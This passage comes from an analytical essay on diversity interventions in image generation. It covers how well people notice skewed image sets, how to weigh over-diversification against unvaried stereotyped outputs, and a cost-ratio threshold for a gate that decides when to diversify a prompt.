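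Users can only correct a skew they notice. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two sets of four images was more diverse. People answered correctly 30% of the time when the question didn't name the attribute to compare, and 82.5% when it did. With eight images per set, accuracy was 53.3% when the question named the attribute, and 77.9% when people also counted the variants first. The images showed things like food and furniture, and people may notice gender or skin colour more quickly, but most users aren't looking for a skew.

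Public anger is a poor guide to how much weight each error should get, for the same reason. A single picture of a Black Nazi soldier is enough for a news story. Someone would have to collect and count the 1,400 unvaried pictures in the worked example before reporting on them, and each user saw only one.

The two errors seem to differ in kind, so their counts, 60 and 1,400, shouldn't be compared directly. A picture of a woman for "a male nurse" is wrong by itself, but pictures of men for "a doctor" are a problem only when the whole set is skewed. None of the 1,400 unvaried pictures is a mistake individually, so each should get a small weight, though their total harm can still be large.

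A developer has to choose a ratio in any case, because every threshold implies one. If a gate can estimate the probability $p$ that an attribute is open, and the costs of wrongly varying it and wrongly leaving it alone are $c_o$ and $c_u$, the total expected cost is lowest when the gate intervenes only if

$$p > \frac{c_o}{c_o + c_u}$$

If both errors are equally bad, the gate should intervene whenever $p$, the probability that the prompt leaves the attribute open, is above 0.5. If over-diversification is nine times as bad as failing to debias an open prompt, it should intervene only when $p$ is above 0.9. A good gate will put $p$ near 1 for "a nurse" and near 0 for "a male nurse", so both thresholds give the same decision. The choice of threshold matters for prompts like "a Viking riding a dragon", where $p$ might be near one half.

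Friedrich and colleagues argue that fairness is inherently subjective and that users should be able to write the instructions themselves. If the gate worked this way, a history teacher could set a high ratio and a stock photographer a low one, which would suit their different prompts. This would be less helpful to the people missing from the pictures, since they usually don't choose the setting.
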